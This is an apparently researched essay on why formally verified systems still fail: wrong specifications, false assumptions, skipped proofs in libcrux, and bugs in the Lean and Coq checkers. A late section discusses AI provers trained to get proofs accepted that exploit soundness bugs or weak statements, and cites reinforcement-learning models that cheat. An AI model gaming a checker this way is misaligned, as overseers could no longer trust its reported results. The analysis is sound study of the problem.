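| "grant" becomes false | G(¬request) | No request ever occurs |
| "request" becomes true | G(F grant) | Grants keep occurring whether or not anyone asks |

A circuit that keeps issuing grants may be fine, although one with no requests is suspicious. Many traffic lights turn green in rotation, so "every car eventually gets a green light" holds whether or not any cars are waiting. Engineers also often apply a standard set of properties to many systems, and some of those properties will be weaker than a particular system could satisfy. These cases contradict the IBM group's "always". Ben-David and Kupferman report that designers tend to dismiss vacuity warnings because so many are false alarms, and that some tools now report only certain kinds.

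They propose ranking the warnings by how likely the stronger property is to hold by chance, with the least likely first. Suppose each signal is on or off with probability ½ at every step. The chance of seeing no request in n steps is (½)ⁿ, which shrinks to 0 as n grows, while the chance that grants keep occurring forever is 1. The warning about a circuit with no requests therefore comes first.

Vacuity checks can apply to any claim of the form "whenever A, then B", including claims about what a neural network does when a feature is active. They do not show that the property is the right one. A circuit could receive requests and grant each an hour late, or grant two at once, and still satisfy the property and pass the vacuity check.

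### What Intel's proofs missed

Intel began to emphasise formal verification of arithmetic after the 1994 Pentium division bug. For the Core i7 processor, an Intel team used proof as the main check on the execution cluster, which carries out the small operations that make up each instruction. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes about twenty person-years of work on more than 2,700 of these micro-operations. The team used some simulation early on but dropped the usual large campaign of random testing.

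Five bugs got past the proof effort. Simulations of the full chip caught two, and the other three reached the first manufactured chips and had to be fixed before the product was ready.

| Bug | Where it surfaced | Why the proofs missed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A floating-point store mishandled negative infinity | Manufactured chip | The specification left the result open in this case |
| When two threads received a setting at the same time, both ended up with the same value | Manufactured chip | Nobody had yet verified this logic |
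| Some memory accesses raised the wrong kind of fault | Manufactured chip | The cluster followed its protocol, but the protocol was wrong |
| A flag for inexact results was set after exact ones | Full-chip simulation | The design and specification both reused older material and missed a planned change |
| Reading a stored constant corrupted the flags of a later comparison | Full-chip simulation | Nobody had yet verified this logic |

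Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five bugs to incorrect specifications and two to unfinished proofs. Fonseca and colleagues found a much smaller share of specification bugs in distributed systems, two of sixteen, but five bugs are too few for a reliable rate. The execution cluster also had fewer bugs in manufactured chips than any other cluster, so the specification errors did not make proof a worse choice than testing. The team thought an automatic comparison with the simulator's reference model would probably have caught at least two of the three specification errors.

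Such a comparison needs an independent source, as the inexact-result flag shows. The design and its specification matched because both had inherited the same outdated behaviour. Full-chip simulation revealed the error because it used a separate model of the architecture.

The team handled assumptions more systematically. Each proof showed roughly that if certain conditions held on the inputs and internal signals, the result equaled the specified function of the source data. When a proof failed because it lacked an assumption about the rest of the chip, the engineers added one. A false assumption could hide a bug, so they turned every external assumption into a checker that ran during full-chip simulations. The checkers led to many corrections. They can only catch violations that occur in a simulation, but they can reveal assumption errors before the finished system fails.

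### Correct results and leaked secrets

Spectre and Meltdown exposed an omission that affected almost everyone who reasoned about processors. A modern processor often guesses which way a branch will go and starts executing instructions before it knows. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results. Reineke gives a simple version of Spectre:

`if (input < A.size) { y = A[input]; z = B[y]; }`

Suppose an attacker supplies an input beyond the end of array A. According to the ISA, the program skips both loads. But the processor may guess that the input is in range, load a secret from beyond the array, and use that secret to choose an address in B. The processor then discards y and z, but the block of B stays in the cache. A later access to that block will be faster, so the attacker can learn about the secret by measuring access times.

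A processor can leak information even when its registers and memory end up exactly as the ISA requires. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) write in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* that such a leak is not a problem "in the classic functional correctness sense". The property used in chip verification was too weak because it covered the results but not what the processor reveals while computing them.

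For people verifying software, the same omission was an assumption error. Cryptographers had long written "constant-time" code, which does not branch on secrets, use them as memory addresses, or pass them to instructions whose duration depends on their operands. Even when a program is correctly proved to follow these rules, its secrets are safe only if the processor has no other way of leaking them, and speculative execution made that assumption false. The seL4 team did state that their confidentiality proof did not cover timing.

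Meltdown exploits a load from memory that the program is not allowed to read. The load causes a fault, but some processors passed the forbidden value to later instructions before the fault took effect. Bar Kama and Kaivola explain that a typical specification requires a load to return the value in memory if there is no fault, and allows any result if there is one. The specification therefore permits a faulting load to return either the forbidden value or zero.

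They looked for similar gaps in the execution cluster of an Intel Core processor using a simple additional property, that the result of every micro-operation must depend only on its source data. This means that for each operation there must be some function f with result = f(sources), but they don't have to specify f. Their simulator runs on named variables instead of specific numbers, so they can list the variables in the result and look for any that should not be there.

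About 2,000 micro-operations write to the main result bus, and the specification left the results of 10.6% of them at least partly unspecified. After the dependency check, 2.2% of the total still failed. In a simplified version of one such leak, a 16-bit operation leaves data in the upper half of the circuit. The next operation uses only 8 bits, so the chip saves power by not updating the upper half, and the old data appears in the unused part of the result. Several previously unknown leaks of this general kind were found in two months of work, and the designers dealt with them before the product shipped. None had caused a functional failure, since the existing proofs ignored those bits.

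### Adding leakage to the specification

A leakage contract extends the ISA with a statement of what each instruction may reveal. Running a program under the contract produces a trace of everything it might leak. A processor satisfies the contract if an attacker observes the same thing in any two runs of a program that start with the same hidden state (such as cache contents) and have the same contract trace. seL4's confidentiality theorem also compares pairs of runs.

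If a processor satisfies a contract and a program's contract trace does not depend on its secrets, the attacker learns nothing about those secrets. In Reineke's division example, a contract under which division reveals only the number being divided is false of the processor. Dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 give the same trace under that contract, but the first takes one cycle and the second takes 32. The processor does satisfy a contract under which division reveals its divisor.

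A contract can also list more leakage than the processor has. The divisor contract does this, because timing reveals only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. Such a contract is safe but makes programmers avoid harmless operations. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors*, therefore derive the contract from the circuit design. Their tool proposes a contract, searches for leaks the contract misses, revises it, and finally proves that it misses none. People still have to choose the kinds of leakage the tool uses to build a contract. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) takes the less demanding approach of testing designs against contracts before manufacture.

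In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) proved in the Rocq proof assistant (formerly Coq) that a small processor with speculation and interrupts satisfies a constant-time contract. Their first contract wrongly omitted writes to two registers that control interrupts, one of which holds the address the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives. A secret written there can affect which instructions run next, and so how long they take. The proof could not succeed until they added these writes to the contract. Earlier work that verified constant-time software for the same family of processors had missed this leak, because a proof about software alone does not require anyone to consider it.

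This error blocked the proof because the contract's guarantees about the hardware were too strong. If the contract had listed too much leakage, the hardware proof would have been easier, but proofs about programs would have been harder. Lau and colleagues combined the two kinds of proof to show that a compiled version of the Salsa20 cipher leaks no secrets through timing on their processor. The final theorem does not mention the contract, so a mistake in the contract could make one of the proofs fail but could not make the theorem false.

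The theorem still depends on a model of memory in which response times can vary with the address but not with the stored data. The work does not include a proof that a real cache fits that model, and it does not cover power consumption or physical attacks.

Current proof methods also cannot handle the complexity of commercial processors, whose designs are usually secret. Researchers instead test finished chips by running a program on pairs of inputs that a contract treats as identical, then looking for differences that an attacker could observe. Reineke cites tests of this kind that found several previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Arm, Intel and the RISC-V project have added guarantees that the timing of certain instructions does not depend on the data they process, but these guarantees do not rule out differences caused by speculation. How to express the guarantees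 precisely as leakage contracts is, in Reineke's view, an open research question.

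## What does a wrong specification look like from the inside?

Arm's and Intel's engineers described most of their specification errors only briefly. The developers of libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust, publish its code, its specification and the settings of its proof tools, so anyone can trace an error there line by line. Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic software, describes three such errors in its February 2026 post *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*. Cryspen, the company that developed libcrux, moved its cryptographic engineering into a spin-off called CE Labs in June 2026 (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026), and the post now uses the new name.

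The three errors concern ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public network and is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024) explains how the developers check the code. A tool called hax translates each Rust function into F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs. The developers add a precondition and a postcondition, and F* tries to prove, with help from an automatic solver called Z3, that the function satisfies the postcondition whenever the precondition holds.

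For example, one small function reduces a number modulo 3329. Its precondition is that the input is within 2²⁶ of zero. Its postcondition is that the output is between −3328 and 3328 and differs from the input by a multiple of 3329. For larger functions, the postcondition refers to separate F* files that restate the ML-KEM standard as mathematics. Two of the three errors were in these files, each in a different one.

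### Rounding by the wrong amount

ML-KEM works with polynomials that have 256 coefficients, each a whole number from 0 to 3328, which takes 12 bits to store. To send less data, a computer compresses each coefficient to d bits, where d is less than 12, and the recipient decompresses it to roughly its original value. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism*, the official standard, defines decompression as multiplying by 3329/2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. ML-KEM also uses decompression with d = 1 to turn message bits into coefficients. 0 stays 0, and 1 becomes 1665, which is 3329/2 (1664.5) rounded up.

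Integer division on a computer discards the remainder, so 7/4 gives 1, although 1.75 is closer to 2. Adding half the divisor first corrects this, since (7 + 2)/4 gives 2. Decompression divides by 2ᵈ, and half of that is 2ᵈ⁻¹, so the right formula is

Decompress(x) = ⌊(3329·x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The F* specification had this instead:

Decompress(x) = ⌊(3329·x + 1664) / 2ᵈ⌋

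Compression, defined just above in the same file, divides by 3329, so 1664 is correct there. The author seems to have used one constant for both operations.

| d | x | Specification | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2496 | 1665 |
| 4 | 0 | 104 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 312 | 208 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

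A Symbolic Software post says that the two formulas disagree on every input for every value of d that ML-KEM uses (1, 4, 5, 10 and 11). This is true except for d = 11. The specification adds 1664 − 2ᵈ⁻¹ too much before dividing by 2ᵈ. For d up to 10, this excess is larger than the divisor, so the result is always at least 1 too high. For d = 11, the excess is 640 and the divisor is 2048, so the result is wrong only when the excess raises the quotient to the next whole number or beyond, which happens for 640 of the 2048 possible inputs. The post also says that decompressing 0 never gives 0, but it does for d = 11.

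A developer could have run a natural sanity check on the specification without finding this error. NIST points out that decompressing a number and then compressing the result always gives back the original number. The wrong formula also has this property for every d below 12, so an attempt to prove it would have succeeded. With d = 1, for example, the formula turns 0 into 832, which compresses back to 0, though 833 would compress to 1.

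Running the specification as a program, as Reid did with Arm's manual, would have been a better test. Encryption deliberately adds small random errors to the coefficients, and an error of only +1 makes a message bit that starts at 832 come out as 1.

### A missing transform and a one-bit lemma

Multiplying two polynomials of this size term by term takes 65,536 multiplications. ML-KEM first applies the number-theoretic transform (NTT), an exact relative of the Fourier transform, which produces another list of 256 numbers in the same range and makes multiplication much faster. Addition works in either form if both polynomials are in the same one. A transformed polynomial can also be added to an ordinary one, but the result is useless, like the sum of 100 and the logarithm of 1,000.

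An ML-KEM ciphertext has two parts, u and v. The standard computes the second as

v = NTT⁻¹(t ∘ y) + e + μ

Here t comes from the recipient's key, y is random, and both are in transformed form. The random error e and the message μ are in ordinary form, so the inverse transform NTT⁻¹ must be applied to the product of t and y before they are added. The specification omitted NTT⁻¹ from this formula, though it included it in the formula for u two lines earlier and in decryption thirty lines later.

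The Rust function that computes v applies the inverse transform, and the English comment above it gives the right formula. Only the function's formal postcondition repeats the specification's mistake.

The third error was in a proof. When libcrux unpacks 24 bytes into sixteen 12-bit numbers, each number can be anything from 0 to 4095. A lemma, an intermediate result used in other proofs, stated that each fits in one bit. Symbolic Software thinks a developer copied it from the lemma for 1-bit numbers and forgot to change the bound. The developer was replacing a step that F* had been accepting without proof, and the change description includes the words "remove admit".

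This is not quite a specification error, because the result that the rest of the proof uses gives the correct bound of 12 bits. The developers derived that bound from the false lemma, and the derivation is valid because a number that fits in one bit also fits in twelve.

### Why no proof failed

In all three cases the Rust code was right and the formal text was wrong, so any attempt to prove that they matched should have failed. In the case of the rounding error, the code does not compute what the wrong definition describes, so nobody could have completed a sound proof that it does. Symbolic Software suggests otherwise, writing that completed proofs would have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. But its later post, *The Verification Facade*, reports an experiment confirming that F* rejects code that violates its postcondition.

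F* had not checked these proofs. It can admit a module, which means accepting every proof in it unchecked, as `sorry` does for a single step in Lean. This lets an engineer work on one part of a large proof before the others are ready. The build settings for libcrux admitted the module for ML-KEM encryption, where F* would otherwise have compared the Rust code with the wrong formulas. The developers had also marked the function that computes v as "lax", so F* did not try to prove its postcondition.

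The false lemma was in a module that took a long time to check. F* admitted such modules, accepting them without proof, unless the setting `VERIFY_SLOW_MODULES` was `yes`. The default was `no`, and Symbolic Software searched the repository and found nothing that set it to `yes`. The lemma's proof also used a tactic, a small program that builds proofs, and this one admitted everything whenever F* ran in lax mode.

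The project's documentation gave a different impression. A table of verification status marked both modules "yes" under all three headings (lax checking, runtime safety and correctness). The public description of Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), the package that contains this code, listed serialization (the packing and unpacking of numbers) and the high-level algorithms among the formally verified parts. But a comment at the top of the serialization file gave its status as "Lax".

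### A multiplication that ignored one of its numbers

Running every proof would not have caught a fourth error. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) found it in the proofs for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. A fast version of the ML-DSA code uses AVX2 instructions, with which Intel processors handle several numbers at once. F* has no access to the processor, so the developers had to describe in F* what each instruction does. Their definition of multiplication for 16-bit numbers amounted to

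mul(x, y) = x · x

By this definition, 3 times 0 is 9.

The developers had hidden the definition from the solver and instead given it roughly five facts about multiplication, such as that multiplying by zero gives zero. They stated these facts as axioms, without proof. Trying to prove them from the definition would have exposed the mistake immediately. This is an assumption error, like CompCert's incomplete descriptions of processor instructions.

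These axioms are false for the definition in the file, but by Symbolic Software's own account they describe ordinary multiplication, which the processor performs. A proof that uses only the axioms can therefore still be right about the processor. Symbolic Software's conclusion that proofs built on these axioms would succeed whether or not the code was correct thus seems too strong. The danger is a proof that also uses the definition, because it could derive 9 = 0, and anything follows from a contradiction.

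Symbolic Software later showed how easily this can happen with hax. It wrote a function that prepares a key for Ed25519, another signature scheme, and made the function set a bit that should be cleared. The next line was an `assume!` statement that the bit was clear. This statement does nothing in Rust, but hax turns it into an axiom in F*, and F* then verified the whole function.

Another example in the same post is overflow, which happens when a result is too large for the space available. The F* model treats an overflow as a crash, whereas a Rust program compiled for release continues with a wrong number. Symbolic Software wrote these programs as demonstrations, so they are evidence about hax and not about bugs in libcrux.

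### What the errors affected

None of the four errors changed what libcrux computes, because the F* files are not part of the program that users run. Independent tests also suggest that libcrux's ML-KEM code was right. In a comparison of several libraries, bshastry (2026) found that libcrux and two independently written implementations produced identical bytes when given the same randomness.

The errors invalidated an assurance. Someone who chose libcrux because of a proof that its encryption matched the standard was actually relying on tests and the care of its programmers, as with an ordinary library.

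The bugs that did affect the product were in code that no proof covered. An advisory in the GitLab database describes one that corrupted a hash function, so ML-KEM could produce wrong shared secrets and ML-DSA could produce invalid signatures. The faulty code was a fallback for processors that lack a particular instruction, and it never ran on the modern ARM machines its author used to test the library.

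Another bug made a security check useless. An ML-DSA signature includes a list of numbers, and the program that verifies it must reject the signature if any of them is too large. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, the limit is γ − β = 131,072 − 78 = 130,994. The libcrux verifier used 2γ − β, which is 262,066. Since the signature format cannot hold a number above 131,072, the check could never reject anything. A malicious signer could create signatures that libcrux accepted and other implementations rejected. Symbolic Software notes that F* accepted the module containing this check without proof, and that Cryspen corrected the code on March 4, 2026, and credited the finder.

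### The developers' reply

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) gave the developers' position on February 12, a week after Symbolic Software's first public criticisms. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who was Cryspen's chief research scientist and had written the ML-KEM specification, argued that proofs eliminate whole classes of bugs from the code they cover, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest. In his experience, the remaining bugs are usually in wrappers and platform-specific code, although his team had twice found errors in the specifications of HACL*, an older library.

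He also stressed that parts of libcrux were unverified, that it was still a pre-release, and that its users had to trust F*, hax and the Rust compiler. "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code," he wrote, adding that he would be very interested to hear of one that verification should have caught. Symbolic Software offered its three errors in response.

By then the two sides were in open dispute. Symbolic Software accuses Cryspen of blocking its GitHub account and closing its proposed fixes, then merging the same fixes under the chief executive's name. Cryspen's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), a security advisory also dated February 12, names Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software as the first to report two of the issues it covers. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively with the developers and be patient while they investigated. Symbolic Software has since published benchmarks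 of an alternative to hpke-rs, another Cryspen library, so it also has a stake in the comparison. Regardless of the dispute, anyone can confirm the rounding error with a pocket calculator.

Whether Bhargavan's claim was true depends on what "verified code" means. The Rust functions were correct, and F* had not checked the modules where it would have encountered the wrong statements. On a strict reading, the three errors were therefore not bugs in verified code, but the project's own table listed those modules as verified. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) uses the term too broadly when it places all four errors in "formally verified specification and proof code", although the usual complaint about that code is that nobody had verified it.

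Bhargavan also wrote that developers had to reverify all the code before merging any change. That requirement is consistent with the skipped proofs if the automatic checks used the default settings, because a module always passes when F* admits it.

Bhargavan said that the company had begun revising its documentation to be more precise. The introduction to Cryspen's *libcrux* has become more cautious over time. A 2025 copy called it "the formally verified crypto library", while a later one calls it "a high-assurance cryptographic library" and directs readers to notes on what has been verified in each part. The later package's one-line description still uses the old phrase.

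Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) reports an error when a developer writes a precondition or postcondition in a form it cannot handle. Earlier versions could silently drop the condition. A failed translation now also makes an automatic check fail. For Lean, the new version generates a theorem for each specified function with `sorry` in place of the proof, so an unfinished proof is at least easy to search for.

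### The same problems at Amazon

Kobeissi sorts failures at the verification boundary into five types and compares libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. He finds the same types in both projects. The projects differ in how systematically they document the limits of their proofs, whether their automatic checks run those proofs, and how clearly they tell users what the proofs cover. He uses "verification theatre" to mean a gap between what a project claims to have verified and what it has actually verified.

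Amazon's library takes its ML-KEM code from an open-source project called mlkem-native. Slides by Amazon Web Services (2026) list what its proofs cover:

| Code | Tool | Proofs for ML-KEM | Properties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | CBMC, a bounded model checker | 191 | Memory safety and type safety |
| Assembly | HOL Light, a proof assistant | 36 | Functional correctness, memory safety and constant-time execution |

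The C proofs rule out errors such as reading past the end of an array, but they do not show that the code computes the right function. If a programmer rounded by the wrong amount in C without causing an overflow, all 191 proofs could still succeed. This guarantee is weaker than the one advertised for libcrux's ML-KEM code, but the slides make its limit easy to see.

Proofs can miss violations of even a modest property. ICMC's *Understanding Formal Verification* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk about memory and type safety, presents mlkem-native as a case where the chosen verification method missed something. The mlkem-native developers maintain a document of more than 500 lines on the scope, assumptions and risks of their proofs, and ask readers to report any risks it omits.

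## How often was the specification at fault?

People wrote about the libcrux errors because something had gone wrong, so we can't use those errors to estimate how common wrong specifications are. Better evidence comes from researchers who picked verified systems without knowing of a particular fault, searched them for bugs, and classified what they found. Fonseca and colleagues did this for three distributed systems and explained each of the 16 bugs they found.

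### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

These systems keep copies of the same data on several servers, so the service keeps running if one crashes. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on which requests to carry out and in what order. These protocols are hard to implement correctly because a message can arrive late, twice or never, and a server can stop halfway through a step.

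| System | Protocol | Promise to clients | Lines of code and proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IronFleet | MultiPaxos | The servers behave like a single server | 34,000 |
| Verdi | Raft | The servers behave like a single server | 54,000 |
| Chapar | Two algorithms for causal consistency | Anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause | 20,000 |

The team read the code and the specifications. They also ran the servers while a tool dropped, repeated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. Over more than eight months of this work, they searched specifically for protocol mistakes and found none.

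For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bug reports from one year for four unverified systems of the same kind. Twelve were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. But the protocol result is good evidence that the proofs worked. A bug can survive in verified code only if a programmer makes a mistake and someone else's mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it.

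Two of the 16 bugs were in specifications. The one in IronFleet's specification concerned repeated requests. If a client asks the servers to add 1 to a counter and the reply gets lost, the client asks again. The servers have to recognise the repeat, or the counter will go up by 2. IronFleet's code recognised repeats, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification.

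IronFleet's developers confirmed this but did not accept that it was a bug. They already knew the specification omitted the requirement, and they thought the application could detect repeats itself. They added a comment to the source code explaining the limit. If we accept their view, the number of specification bugs falls to one.

The other was in a test program for Chapar. One client uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded", and a second client that sees the post should be able to see the photo. The program was supposed to report a fault if the photo was missing, but it checked for a missing post instead. That check was in a branch that ran only when the post was there, so it could never fail and the property was vacuous.

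Three bugs were in verification tools. IronFleet's build program read the verifier's report only as far as the error count, so it missed any prover crash reported after that. The IronFleet package also combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash on starting. Together, these two bugs made every program pass, even one that asserted something false. The third bug made the verifier report success if the user interrupted it. All three were outside the part of the verifier that checks proofs.

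The other eleven were in the unverified shim layer. Five involved communication, three involved the disk, and three involved limits on resources such as memory. Nine of the eleven could make servers crash or hang.

One bug in Chapar arose because its algorithms assume that the network delivers every message exactly once, but its servers sent updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or repeat packets. If an old update arrived twice, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data. A client could then read a reply but not the message it answered.

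### Two, five or thirteen

The specification was at fault in 2 of the 16 cases by the narrow definition and in 13 by the broad one.

The larger number follows almost automatically from the definition. If a system with a complete and valid proof still does something nobody wanted, either the property allowed that behaviour or one of the proof's premises was false. The broad count therefore includes every bug except those that keep the proof from being valid. Here those are the three tool bugs, which leaves 13 of the 16.

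We can separate written premises from code that was simply trusted. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network meets the conditions stated in their model. The running system did not meet one of those conditions, so Chapar's three shim-layer bugs are assumption errors. Adding them to the two property errors gives 5 of the 16 bugs.

Some of Verdi's bugs look more like ordinary programming mistakes. Its server used line breaks to separate commands but did not handle line breaks inside the text that clients sent, so a client could insert a second command. Calling this a specification error is defensible, but the label would not help anyone prevent similar bugs, whereas testing or verifying the shim layer would.

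Another of Verdi's bugs is harder to classify. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing requests ran out of stack memory and crashed the leading server. The function came from verified code and computed the right list, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no shim-layer bugs. All four of its bugs were in the specification or the tools. As developers verify more of a system, we should expect the specification's share of the remaining bugs to rise, even if the specification is no worse than before.

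### Cryptography, compression and a conference website

Firefox and Linux both use HACL*, the older cryptographic library that libcrux partly builds on. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified F*. Bhargavan reports that the team twice found errors in the high-level specifications between 2017 and 2026. Both times they had to change the code as well as the proofs, so the errors probably affected what the library computed.

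Users found more bugs in the C stubs than in the specifications, although the stubs are only about 1% of the generated code. The stubs are 1,800 lines of unverified code that handle matters such as the order in which a machine stores bytes. Bhargavan does not say how many bugs users found in them.

For libcrux and its companion hpke-rs, Kobeissi lists 13 bugs, nine in unverified code and four in specification and proof code. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, a counter overflowed and the program reused a nonce, a number that must never repeat with the same key. Two of the other four, the wrong rounding constant and the missing transform, are property errors in the sense used here, so the narrow count is 2 of 13. The false definition of multiplication is an assumption error, and the one-bit lemma is a mistake inside a proof.

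Symbolic Software's *CE Labs’ Approach to TLS* (2026) adds five bugs in three related projects. The amount of unverified code in libcrux also matters when interpreting these counts. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, F* checks the proofs for only 58.4% of the deployed ML-KEM code.

AI agents wrote the code and proofs of lean-zip, a Lean version of the zlib compression library. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend of testing by another AI agent, Claude. Before the testing, the experimenter removed the theorems and documentation in case Claude gave up when it learned that the code was verified.

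Claude used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of deliberately odd inputs. After 105,823,818 runs it had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere:

- **Lean's runtime.** To store n bytes, the runtime asks for 24 + n bytes of memory. A malicious ZIP file can claim that n is 2⁶⁴ − 1. The sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more into them.
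- **The archive parser.** This part of lean-zip had no theorems. It believed whatever size the file claimed, so a file of 156 bytes could make the program ask for more memory than any machine has and crash.

Neither bug came from a wrong property, although the experimenter calls the parser bug "a missing specification". The result is also weaker evidence about lean-zip's specification than it might seem from the number of runs. Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs that have not been proved correct, and fuzzing for crashes would not reveal a theorem that was too weak. The theorem about compressing and decompressing, taken alone, would be true of two functions that returned their input unchanged.

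*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2026) surveys 32 verified systems in use. In 22 of them, the developers had to rely on something unverified. CoCon, a website for managing academic conferences, has a proof that its core does not leak confidential information, but the second conference to use it ran into a bug in the unverified web interface that could expose private data. The survey also reports three specification errors, found by manual inspection, in Ironclad Apps, a set of verified network programs.

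### How often was the proof checker at fault?

None of the failures above came from a bug in a proof checker's core, but such bugs are not rare. People find about one critical bug a year in Coq, typically one that lets the checker accept a proof of False, the statement that can never be true.

The mathematics behind Coq has held up much better than the program. Sozeau, Forster and colleagues note in *Coq Coq Codet!* (2019) that nobody had found an inconsistency in the underlying theory in 30 years. The kernel that implements the theory had 18,000 lines, and *Coq Coq Correct!* attributes its bugs to code that relies on unwritten rules, which later changes can easily break. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) also mentions unexpected interactions between parts of the system.

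Coq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs since version 8.0, with more than 50 entries and usually a note on how risky each one is. For many entries, the developers note that nobody is likely to trigger the bug by chance. But in three releases, arithmetic with large numbers was wrong on every 32-bit machine. Someone found another bug, which the developers thought people "could" exploit by mistake, by running Coq's separate checker on a large mathematics library. One entry is a specification error, a false axiom about comparing floating-point numbers.

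Lean had few such bugs until 2026. On July 22, it received a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs, would not have accepted a false proof that relied on that bug. Six days later, the developers fixed the bug behind the false Collatz proof, which could make Comparator accept a false proof.

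The Collatz bug involved a type with a parameter that the rest of its definition never used. The kernel dropped the parameter before checking it, so a proof could contain nonsense there and still pass. de Moura published a fix an hour after receiving the report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug because its developer had adapted that part from the official kernel. An additional checker gives much less protection if it shares code with an existing one.

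The string bug that Ilunga describes came later. If a program requested one byte of text at an enormous position, Lean's logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole text. This made it possible to "prove" in Lean that an empty string equalled a non-empty one. Listing the proof's axioms would have revealed an extra one, which shows that the proof relies on the compiler.

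VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print assumptions omits unsafe universe checking* describes a known bug in Coq, now called Rocq. The bug lets a proof of False pass an audit by the command that lists axioms, although the separate checker rejects the proof. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) records a different flaw in Rocq's checks, which had a fix within about six weeks.

### Provers that look for any accepted proof

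Lean's known kernel bugs require the unusual route that the Collatz exploit took, so someone doing ordinary proofs is unlikely to hit one by accident. That is less reassuring for an AI system that developers train or instruct to produce any proof the checker accepts. Suppose each attempt has probability t of being a real proof and probability e of exploiting a bug. Among accepted proofs, the share that are fake is

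e / (e + t)

If t is one in ten and e is one in a billion, almost no accepted proofs are fakes. If the statement is false, t is 0 and every accepted proof is a fake, however small e is. If the statement is true but extremely hard to prove, t is close to 0 and most accepted proofs can still be fakes. More attempts make it more likely that a fake is accepted, and e may also rise if the model learns from accepted proofs.

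AI has made such bugs easier to find. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the Collatz bug to prove that 0 = 1 without visible axioms. He quotes de Moura's prediction that this will keep happening, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". But in these cases people were looking for bugs or demonstrating one, and Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit one unasked.

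Two formal-methods practitioners, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether this will become a practical problem. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max predicts that within a year, someone will publish a flawed AI-written proof of an important result that passes Comparator and survives at least 48 hours of expert attention. His main reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, regularly produces models that cheat. He adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its Lean bugs on purpose or a model found some while trying to earn a reward.

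Thomas also expects models to cheat but thinks experts will catch them sooner. A proof must pass through a plain data file that cannot run code, and experts can examine that file in many ways. An exploit that gets past the kernel often fails elsewhere. For example, if someone writes the bad declaration from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel.

Thomas seems to have the better argument about kernel bugs, at least for results that attract attention. Running another checker takes little time. Sutherland reports that nanoda checked the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis in less than 28 minutes. A small software project may not have dozens of volunteers checking its proofs, but it can run the same programs.

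More checkers do not help if the statement is wrong. The bet covers this case too, and Thomas admits he says little about it. A system rewarded for accepted proofs can exploit a weak property without finding a bug in the checker. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities could guard against this because experts had already agreed on the statement. They put it in a separate file that did not depend on the new proof, and used two tools to compare it with the theorem the proof established.

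### The combined record

The table lists the systems described so far. There, CompCert's formal rules for C count as part of its property, and its descriptions of processors count as assumptions.

| System | Size or extent of search | Errors | Property errors | Where the others arose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| seL4 | About 10,000 lines of code, over 15 years of use | No total | No count | Boot code, hardware assumptions and other unverified parts |
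| CompCert and CompCert-KVX | About 100,000 lines of Coq in 2016 | 10 kinds | 1 | 2 in descriptions of processors, 7 in unverified steps |
| Intel Core i7 execution cluster | Over 2,700 micro-operations | 5 | 3 | 2 in logic without a finished proof |
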